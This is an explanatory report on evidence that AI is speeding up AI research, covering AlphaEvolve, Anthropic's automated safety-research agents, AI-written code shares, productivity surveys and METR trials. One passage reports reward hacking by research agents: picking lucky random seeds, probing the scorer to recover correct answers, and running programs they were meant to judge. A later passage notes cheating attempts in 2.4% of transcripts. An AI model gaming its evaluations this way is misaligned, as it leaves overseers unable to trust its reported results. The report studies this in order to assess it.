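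Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the system's launch, reports wider use of AlphaEvolve, which is now a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, it found better rules for deciding what a cache should discard, a task that had previously taken people months. It also cut the surplus data that Google's Spanner database writes to disk by 20% and provided ideas for compiling software that make it nearly 9% smaller. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, which would matter most for a safety threshold.

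Some AlphaEvolve customers reported much larger gains than Google's own. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up the training of its molecular models about fourfold. These gains were probably larger because the companies' code had more room for improvement than Gemini's, the same explanation that applied to Anthropic's training-code test. They are therefore weak evidence of how much AlphaEvolve could help a leading AI developer.

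### Dividing the credit

The Google cases are among the strongest evidence that AI caused a gain. The company knows which code came from AlphaEvolve, engineers can read that code, and the data-centre figure is an average over real operation. The evidence doesn't rely on programmers' impressions of how much faster they work. The chip circuit also had to pass checks that it still computed the right results, and VentureBeat reports that Google's chip designers validated it.

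It is harder to say how much credit belongs to the language model. People choose the problem and write the evaluator, and a bad evaluator rewards useless programs. Google DeepMind reported that it could set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the scoring that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Both can be true, because a first run is quick to set up when the score is obvious, but people often have to see bad solutions before they know what they should have asked for.

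The search program also contributed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same general type, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems. Google's particular combination of models and search was therefore not essential for those five. The nine were set problems, though, and the result does not show whether CodeEvolve could have found the Gemini kernel.

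AI's contribution also depends on what would have happened without it. Google says AlphaEvolve reduces the work of optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which implies that experts could have made at least some of the same improvements. If engineers would have found the faster Gemini kernel six months later, AI contributed six months of savings, whereas it contributed all of the savings if they would never have done the work. Google has not said which case is closer to the truth.

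Google also chose which results to publish. It reported that on more than 50 open mathematics problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%, but for its own infrastructure it reported only the successes. Davis asked how much human time and computing power the results took, and how many attempts, including the failures. He wrote that he had too little information to judge the infrastructure gains in depth. Leaving out the failures does not cast doubt on the 1% gain, but it prevents anyone from estimating how often AlphaEvolve produces such a gain, and the calculations above show that frequency matters far more to the pace of progress than any single success.

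AlphaEvolve sped up the Gemini kernel by finding a better way to divide the work. That speedup doesn't depend on one of AlphaEvolve's most publicised results, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. Davis points out that these can be multiplications of complex numbers, each of which takes three ordinary multiplications. The new method could therefore need more work than the old one for the real-valued matrices used in most applications.

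### Agents that run the experiments

AlphaEvolve searches for code that scores higher on a fixed metric. Research also involves forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and working out why an experiment failed. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a project in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents do these things with little supervision. The agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

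The weak teacher was a small open model with about half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

For example, if the weak teacher gets 60% right and the student would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that brings the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

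Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Each agent proposed ideas, trained models and analysed the results in its own isolated environment, and shared findings and code with the others. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At the $150 an hour that METR has assumed for human experts, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800. The agents therefore got a far better result for roughly the same money, though this comparison leaves out the cost of designing the project and of the computing power that the two people used.

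The comparison favours the agents in some respects. They had about seven times as many working hours and could invent new methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that this let the agents tune their methods to the test data, so the 0.97 result is probably too high.

Some agents cheated. They tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. They also worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. On a coding version of the task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and after they patched them, new ones appeared.

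Anthropic later wrote that "Direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". The project, which involved 800 hours of machine work, included a test of how much this role mattered. Researchers gave each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction in one condition and no direction in the other. The directions made a large difference. Agents without them soon settled on the same few approaches, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score.

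In trial runs, however, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. Wen and colleagues also argue that an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's wastes information because it uses only the final score. If training breaks down because of one bad setting, such a search may discard the whole idea, whereas an agent can read the logs, fix the setting and try again. These observations come from development runs, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

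The agents' top method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on the mathematics data. The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas, which had reached a PGR of 0.78, on the production model Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which is within the noise, though the researchers suspect they applied the idea badly. The project shows that the agents can do research on a problem that can be scored automatically, but it has no measured effect on a production model.

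A follow-up tested Claude in conditions closer to production. Anthropic had Claude look for fixes to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, and measured how far each fix moved a model towards a perfect score on safety benchmarks. It then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. Anthropic's normal training closed 72% of the gap in the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best solution used just over 2,000 training examples, about 1/15,000 of what the normal procedure needs.

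The saving is striking, but Sonnet 5 had an easier job than Anthropic's staff because it worked towards a set of benchmarks, while the staff also had to deal with problems that have no benchmark. Anthropic calls the results early signs that the method could become practical and does not report using it on a released model. Not much of the underlying science was new, either. In the work on flattery, 98% of the proposed methods relied on one published technique. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%.

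The follow-up's human comparison is weaker than the first project's. On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for six experienced safety researchers. But the researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing a score, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic itself does not regard this as a direct comparison.

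OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In September 2026 it announced that, by its own metrics, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Outside the large companies, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted results in March 2026 from an experiment called autoresearch. According to Louie in *TAI #195*, agents in the experiment found improvements to neural-network training that carried over to other settings.

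### The model that helped to create itself

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the new coding model the company's first "that was instrumental in creating itself". In a literal sense this is credible. OpenAI's staff used early versions of the model while they were still developing the later ones, and the announcement gives a fair number of examples:

- Researchers used it to monitor and debug the training run, and to analyse how the model's behaviour differed from that of its predecessors.
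- Engineers used it to find bugs in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, and to adjust the number of chips to demand during the launch.
- A data scientist built new data pipelines with it, and it summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes.

None of the examples includes an estimate of how much sooner the model was ready or how much better it became. OpenAI wrote of a "powerful acceleration" of its teams but gave no number. In the announcement, OpenAI also said that the model runs 25% faster for users because of better infrastructure, but didn't say whether Codex helped improve that infrastructure. We also don't know how much of the work the previous model could have done. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines that Codex had "built itself" an overstatement, since other software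 companies were using AI for similar jobs. For a threshold determination, the claim establishes that AI took part in many stages of development, but not how much it contributed.

OpenAI's next claim of this kind was more specific. According to the newsletter Natural 20, GPT-5.5 analysed weeks of traffic data and wrote new rules for spreading requests across OpenAI's chips, which made the system produce text more than 20% faster. OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-5.5 below High for self-improvement. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continued to tune these rules, and OpenAI says the improvements "dramatically reduced" the cost of running its models. Staff also used Sol to speed up the computation that produces its text.

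These gains affect finished models, including research agents, and a company that can run its agents more cheaply can run more of them. Tadepalli's paper models how such gains feed back into AI research. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets out of each unit of computing power on those tasks. For AI progress to keep accelerating with no additional chips or people, both have to improve fast enough. In his simulations, that happens 49% of the time, and efficiency is the weaker of the two 80% of the time. If he is right, small efficiency gains deserve more attention than their size suggests, because they add up in the area where progress is more likely to fall short. His model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments and training, which could stop the acceleration anyway.

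Google's most recent claim is the broadest and the hardest to trace. In November 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had helped speed up the development of the Gemini 4 models (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*). Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he gave no details of how Google applies recursive self-improvement, and that he also credited investments from six or seven months earlier. A claim about whole models is more relevant to an effect threshold than a 1% saving is, but without a named improvement or a measured effect, nobody can work out how much AI contributed.

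### Machine-made gains before AlphaEvolve

Computers were improving AI before language models could write useful code. From 2016, Google researchers developed neural architecture search, in which a program proposes designs for a neural network, trains each one and uses the results to choose the next. Some of these designs outperformed those of human experts. Romero (2025), in *How Google Created an AI That Improves Itself*, lists several later systems from DeepMind: AlphaTensor (2022) found faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaDev (2023) found faster sorting algorithms, and AlphaChip (2024) improved the layout of Google's own chips. Machine learning was also applied to compilers before AlphaEvolve. According to slides from LLVM (2025), AlphaEvolve's pilot project in compilers was a size-reduction problem with a clear score, which an earlier method called MLGO had already used.

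Nobody treated these systems as having crossed an AI research threshold. The earliest ones came before any such threshold existed, since the first frameworks date from 2023. A better reason to discount them is that they are part of the history against which companies now measure acceleration. If architecture search helped make algorithms more efficient in 2018, its contribution is already included in the yearly growth that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024. Newer systems have to contribute more than the older ones did to speed progress up beyond that rate.

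They might well do so, because they are much more general. Architecture search could only design networks, and according to Davis, DeepMind conceded that it could not extend AlphaTensor beyond its original problems. AlphaEvolve can work on anything that people can write as a program and score automatically. Anthropic's agents also need a score, but they can devise the experiments themselves. The need for a score still excludes much of the research that calls for judgement.

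More people can now test how widely the method works. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers in December 2025, and Google made it generally available in July 2026. Companies can take much longer to disclose how they use such systems internally. When Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the scheduling rule it found had been in production for over a year, so the rule and the models that found it date from before mid-May 2024. Google had therefore been using AI-discovered code to place jobs in its data centres for at least five months when Anthropic added its first AI research threshold in October 2024, seven months before the AlphaEvolve announcement.

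## What does it show that AI writes most of a laboratory's code?

AlphaEvolve's gains came from a few pieces of code that engineers could trace and time. Most AI-written code is more ordinary, such as bug fixes, tests and tools for launching experiments, and there is too much of it to trace each piece. Companies report this work as a single percentage, the share of their code that AI writes.

Google has the longest series of figures, which *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (Jacobs) traces from October 2024. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds the intermediate figures. *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (The Next Web, 2026) gives the figure for OpenAI. Two Anthropic executives have spoken of 90%, one in a conversation examined in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (Redwood Research)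 and the other on a podcast described in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* (Thubron). Anthropic itself has published a lower figure, based on its own measurements.

| Date | Speaker | Code in question | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | New code | About 25% |
| April 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | Google's code | "Well over 30%" |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | New code | 50% |
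| October 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Code on "many teams" | 90% |
| April 22, 2026 | Pichai | New code that engineers have approved | 75% |
| April 30, 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | The company's code | About 80% |
| May 2026 | Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief | The company's code | "90%-plus" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Lines merged into its codebase | Over 80% |

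Google's percentage covers the whole company, including Search, Ads and YouTube, so it is weak evidence about the people who build Gemini. The figure dates from April and is getting old, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited it on October 21. Brockman seems to have been estimating, since he added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. Only Anthropic's "over 80%" comes with an account of how the company counted.

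### How to count a week's code

The first coding assistants suggested the next few words as a programmer typed. A company could count the suggestions programmers accepted, or calculate what share of all characters typed or accepted came from those suggestions. Agents write whole files, so companies now tend to count the lines in merged changes, which are changes added to the shared codebase. Raw line counts need cleaning. When Epoch AI studied 7,524 merged changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it left out automated accounts and code that contributors had imported wholesale.

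Some figures are self-reported. DX, a company that measures software teams' work, asks developers how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote, and the average answer in early 2026 was about 30%. A survey by the code-checking company Sonar put the share at 42% for 2025, but that figure included code that AI had "significantly assisted".

AI's share of the code also depends on who gets credit when a person edits its draft. Suppose an engineer merges 1,000 lines in a week. She typed 400, an agent wrote 500 that she left unchanged, and she rewrote the other 100 from the agent's draft. The agent also wrote 3,000 lines of scripts for charts and quick checks, which she ran once and deleted.

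| Counting rule | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Merged lines, with credit to whoever changed the line last | 500 of 1,000, or 50% |
| Merged lines, with credit to whoever wrote the first draft | 600 of 1,000, or 60% |
| All lines, scripts included, with credit for the first draft | 3,600 of 4,000, or 90% |
| Merged changes that contain any of the agent's work | Up to 100% |

Each of the four rules resembles one that companies or researchers use. Meta, for example, wanted 55% of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted" by the end of 2025, which is a much easier target than 55% of lines. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counted proposed changes that named an agent as co-author, across a million repositories of critical open-source software. The share of such changes rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The count would not include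 changes made with an agent that the developer didn't name.

The highest figure comes from OpenAI, where Codex produces 99.8% of the tokens (fragments of text) that the company's AI tools generate each week. This figure excludes what staff type themselves. For the average OpenAI worker, Codex's share is a little over 85%. The company-wide share is higher because people who use Codex generate far more tokens than those who don't.

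Much of the dispute over how much of Anthropic's code AI writes comes down to whether scripts are counted. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later he said that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when his interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he limited the claim to many teams. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, drew partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff and estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines. It thought the share might be nearer 90% if every useful script were included. Anthropic now makes the same distinction, since the 90% its leaders cite includes scripts and experimental code and its 80% figure does not. The 80% figure is probably too low, because the company's system for crediting lines misses some of Claude's and the total includes code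 that conventional programs generated.

### Eight times as much code

The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much code is written in total. A 90% share could mean that people type as much as before and total output has risen tenfold, or that total output is unchanged and people type a tenth of what they used to.

Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code its typical engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

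If Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code and each engineer merges eight times as much as in 2024, the other 20% is still 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude are surely not writing 60% more code by hand than before. If Claude's share were 95%, the rest would be 0.4 times the 2024 output, which is easier to believe. So either Claude writes well over 80% of the code, or conventional programs generate much of the rest.

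Amdahl's formula shows that the eightfold increase in code can't mean engineers did eight times as much of the same work. If they kept the same mix of coding and other tasks, both would have to grow eightfold. Even instant coding would allow that only if coding had taken up seven-eighths of the working day. If it had taken up half, output could at most double. Most of the extra code must therefore reflect a change in the work, with more lines going into each project than before.

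Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, worked out what the figure implies when people can change the mix. He multiplies code and other work together, each raised to the power of its share of working time before AI:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If β is 0.5, roughly the median answer from people he asked, and AI helps only with code, eight times as much code yields √8, or 2.83, times as much research. The result hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, people spend the time they save on other work. They might code for only 17% of their time, so merging eight times as much code would require coding about 23 times faster, and research output would be 2.75 times the original. If it is a good substitute, they might code for 95% of their time at only 4.2 times the old speed, and research output would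 be 3.07 times the original.

The model treats every line as equal to a line from before AI. Kwa lists reasons to doubt that, including that AI code may be wordier. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. A factor of 1.83, which he calls sketchy, would cut the eightfold output to 4.4 and the research gain to about 2. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* also reports that the median proposed change grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. But wordiness is a poor explanation for the recent rise at Anthropic, from 2.5 times the old output in late 2025 to 8 times by mid-2026, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

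People also use AI to write code they would once have skipped. Kwa's colleagues at METR have had AI redo a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. He guesses that such code may be worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code, and that some people produce it because it's fun. After these deductions, he estimates that coding agents raise researchers' output about 2.5 times, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

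Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even a true 90% share would mean less than a doubling of engineers' productivity, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader replied that he would expect at least a fourfold gain if the 90% referred to merged code, since good organisations don't merge rubbish. That reply has some force against the example of deleted scripts, but less against sound, unimportant code, which can still pass review.

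Even Kwa's figure of 2.5 corresponds to less than a doubling of the pace of progress once compute is included. In the Cobb–Douglas model of labour and compute, progress is 1.3 times as fast when *a* is 0.3, and 1.9 times as fast when *a* is 0.7.

### Is the code any good, and who reads it?

Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though opinion is divided. Staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. By May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, so the figure depends partly on how well one Claude spots another's mistakes.

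Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Is Catching Up To Anthropic in AI Coding*, reports that developers outside the companies approved about 74% of the changes that Codex and Claude Code proposed, in a collection of more than 300,000 changes. The share of merged lines written by AI is a better measure than its share of all generated code because it excludes the rejected quarter, but its value still depends on how carefully developers read the changes they approve.

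Human review of code is now in short supply. Suppose an engineer spent five hours a week in 2024 reviewing her colleagues' code. At eight times the volume and with the same care per line, she would need 40 hours. Anthropic confirms that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it merges. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement. But when Claude both writes and reviews the code, a flaw that one copy doesn't recognise may well get past the other.

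Some of the additional code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. It shouldn't count as four years of research labour, because nobody would have spent four years on it and fewer interface errors mostly benefit customers. In the example Google highlights, agents and engineers finished a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. A migration moves existing software to a new system, so it can add many lines to AI's share of the code without adding any new idea about how to train a model.

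### One share, two speeds of progress

If coding used to take 30% of the time of a company's researchers and AI now wrote all the code instantly, progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast, assuming fixed compute and an *a* of 0.5. People would still have to choose the experiments, correct the agents when they went wrong and wait for chips.

OpenAI's account of its own research in September 2026 resembles this case. People set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal part of what the agents write. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown significantly. Google DeepMind reported in October that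 AI wrote most of its production code but that the company's progress had not sped up significantly.

A similar share of AI-written code could accompany a much larger effect on AI development. Anthropic argues that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. If that is right, agents that ran this loop with little supervision could automate most of what drives progress, even if people still made the big decisions. The share of code written by AI would barely change, because it was already near its ceiling when agents were only writing what people had asked for. It may therefore saturate, as benchmarks do, before the developments that an AI research threshold is meant to detect.

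### What a company can do with the figure

The share of code written by AI is still practical to track, because a company can calculate it every week for every team from records it already keeps. Redwood Research has criticized the measure but thinks the share of merged lines is worth tracking, because it is somewhat informative and easier to measure than the total speed-up.

The speed of the rise is also informative. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI went from low single digits to over 80% in about fifteen months. Its output per engineer had been flat for four years and started to climb when Claude became able to run code. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so AI is by far the most likely cause of the increase in output. The evidence is weaker at companies where managers push engineers to use AI. Google ties some performance reviews to the use of AI tools, according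 to Jacobs, and Meta set a target for the first half of 2026 that 65% of engineers in some teams would write more than three-quarters of their committed code with AI.

In a threshold decision, a low share of AI-written code would be more conclusive than a high one. A company where AI writes 5% of the code has not automated its research, whatever its models score on tests. A share of 80% or 90% removes that reason for ruling out automation, but it does not establish that Anthropic's models could replace its research staff or that the company's progress has doubled. The measure is better suited to assessing OpenAI's High level, which concerns help to researchers, but OpenAI would still need to know how useful the extra code was.

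The figure is strongest as evidence of dependence. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. If the company discovered that Claude was tampering with its work and had to withdraw it, it would lose the system that writes at least four-fifths of its new code and reviews every change. A high code share is direct evidence for the entry in Anthropic's policy that covers AI systems a company relies on heavily. The evidence would be better still if companies also published how many changes they merge that no person has read.

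## How much faster do researchers work with AI?

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive, based on a Slack poll of 130 people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that the gain was closer to 1.55 times. By November, staff with access to an unreleased model were reporting a twelvefold gain. Nobody has measured the gain well, but the better evidence suggests it was between 1.5 and 2.5 times in mid-2026 and has probably grown since.

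Part of the disagreement is about what "productive" means. Redwood Research lists several readings of a fourfold productivity gain. AI might help as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It might help as much as having four times as many employees, which is worth less because some steps in a project have to wait for others. Or last week's work might have taken four weeks without AI.

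On that last reading, unimportant work can produce a large gain. Suppose a researcher works 160 hours a month. With AI, she finishes a project that would have taken her 200 hours alone. She also builds interactive charts that would have taken 280 hours by hand, time she would never have spent on them. This work would have taken 480 hours without AI, so she can truthfully say she is three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much as 40 hours of her work without AI, she has produced 240 hours' worth of work in 160 hours, a gain of 1.5 times. METR calls the first a gain in speed and the second a gain in value, and considers value much closer to what matters for AI progress.

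Anthropic seems to have meant something fairly weak by its fourfold gain, because it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research thinks the pace would double if staff really worked about five times as fast.

### What people report

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how AI changed their speed and the value of their work. The median reported speedup was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways: how long last month's work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would need, and what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. The median gains ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected the first and third questions to give matching answers, but they did not, so people probably find such questions hard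 to answer. Respondents also estimated that their gain had been 1.3x a year earlier and would be 2.5x a year later.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Participants who used AI more reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that they lowered their answers because they knew about its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

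METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. It doubted the reports of two others and had too little information about two more. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this person's output had grown more in quantity than in value.

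Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each new model:

| Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Heavy users of an earlier Claude model | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
| 130 staff, on Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 4 times |
| Staff using Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
| Staff using the most capable internal model (autumn 2026) | About 12 times |

The twelvefold figure appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the result of an 11-week investigation. According to The Indian Express, it is an average from informal Slack polls and interviews. A few very high answers can raise such an average considerably. For example, if nine people answer 3 and a tenth answers 93, the average is 12. Among the earlier heavy users, whose answers wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong, the gap between median and mean suggests that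 some gave very high figures too.

In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers.

The rise from 4 to 12 in about half a year may be more informative than either figure. If people exaggerate by a constant factor, the real gain also tripled. But the exaggeration may also grow, because someone who hasn't written code by hand for months has to guess how long it would take, and the people who get the strongest model first are probably among the keenest users.

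### What happened when METR took AI away

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they needed to do on their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for and compared the times. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

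The slowdown is out of date, because the agents of late 2026 are far more capable than the tools these developers used. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents to METR's survey a year later made an error of the same size, a reported increase of 2x was really about 1.3x.

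METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. The ten developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast. The 47 new developers took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals included slowdowns of up to 9%.

METR nevertheless thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did, between 30% and 50% said that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

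A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers leave out even a few of the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. If she submits only the seven to the trial, the measured saving is 10%. Across all ten, her time falls from 100 hours to 66, a saving of 34%.

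After submitting their tasks, some developers were also less likely to finish the ones METR assigned to the group without AI, and one finished none of those. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR now considers this method unreliable but still takes the results as a sign that newer models speed developers up.

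The cost of such trials also rises as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes two hours with AI and twenty without costs $100 in the AI group and $1,000 in the other. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, tasks that it sets itself, and a design in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none. The results would not automatically apply to an AI company, where researchers have to wait for scarce chips before they can test an idea. The open-source developers in METR's trials rarely had to.

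### What OpenAI's logs record

OpenAI has published two studies of how its researchers use agents, both based mainly on records of actual use. In the September 2026 study, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day. The total adds up the hours of agents running at the same time, including those that other agents start.

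Running time measures activity, and poor work can take longer than good work. An agent that spends six hours on failed attempts before it fixes a bug counts as three-quarters of an agent-workday, while one that fixes the same bug in ten minutes counts as almost nothing.

By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This figure includes weekends, so it is not directly comparable with the 3.1. If researchers work five days a week, it equals about 8 per human workday, and the May figure equals about 0.7. The May figure fits OpenAI's statement that before June its agents ran for less total time than its people worked.

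At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily spending on agents also rose, from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Researchers surely didn't become four times as productive in those two months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that spending can also rise because people switch to more expensive models or because the models and their software behave differently.

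OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a taxonomy from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agent output. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs.

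High-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output, but OpenAI measured that share in tokens, which makes planning look small. A decision to abandon an experiment might take 20 tokens, while its code takes 20,000. Even if agents made half of the decisions, planning could still be a tiny fraction of their output. OpenAI's interviews with researchers are better evidence that people still do most of the planning.

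The November study also covers whether the work succeeded. In its success rates, which rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on longer ones, only tasks that agents finished without human help count as successes. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives success rates for more kinds of work than OpenAI's own summary does:

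| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports broader averages of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The high score for monitoring may partly reflect how rarely training runs fail. If most runs are healthy, an agent can be right most of the time by reporting no problems, so its average would be weak evidence of whether it catches the rare failure that ruins a run.

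A simple calculation turns success rates into time saved. A researcher who delegates a task spends some time explaining it and checking the result, and if the agent fails, she does the task herself:

expected time = explaining and checking + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

Suppose a researcher can do a task herself in three hours, or spend half an hour explaining it to an AI and checking the result, then do it herself if the AI fails. At March's success rate of 23%, delegating takes 2.8 hours on average, which is barely worth the trouble. At October's 46%, it takes 2.1 hours, so she works 1.4 times as fast. She works about 2.7 times as fast on monitoring, where the success rate is 79%, but only 1.1 times as fast on inference and serving code, where it is 25%.

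The calculation is too harsh because it treats every failed attempt as worthless. People stepped in on more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded, so agents clearly helped with many tasks they could not have finished alone. If someone can correct an agent in ten minutes, the researcher still saves most of the day.

### How a model judged the agents' work

OpenAI used a model, which it calls an "agentic classifier", to judge whether its agents had succeeded. The September success rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. OpenAI sorted the remaining tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It explained little about how the classifier judged success. It used an updated method for the November comparison, so the two studies' success rates may not be comparable.

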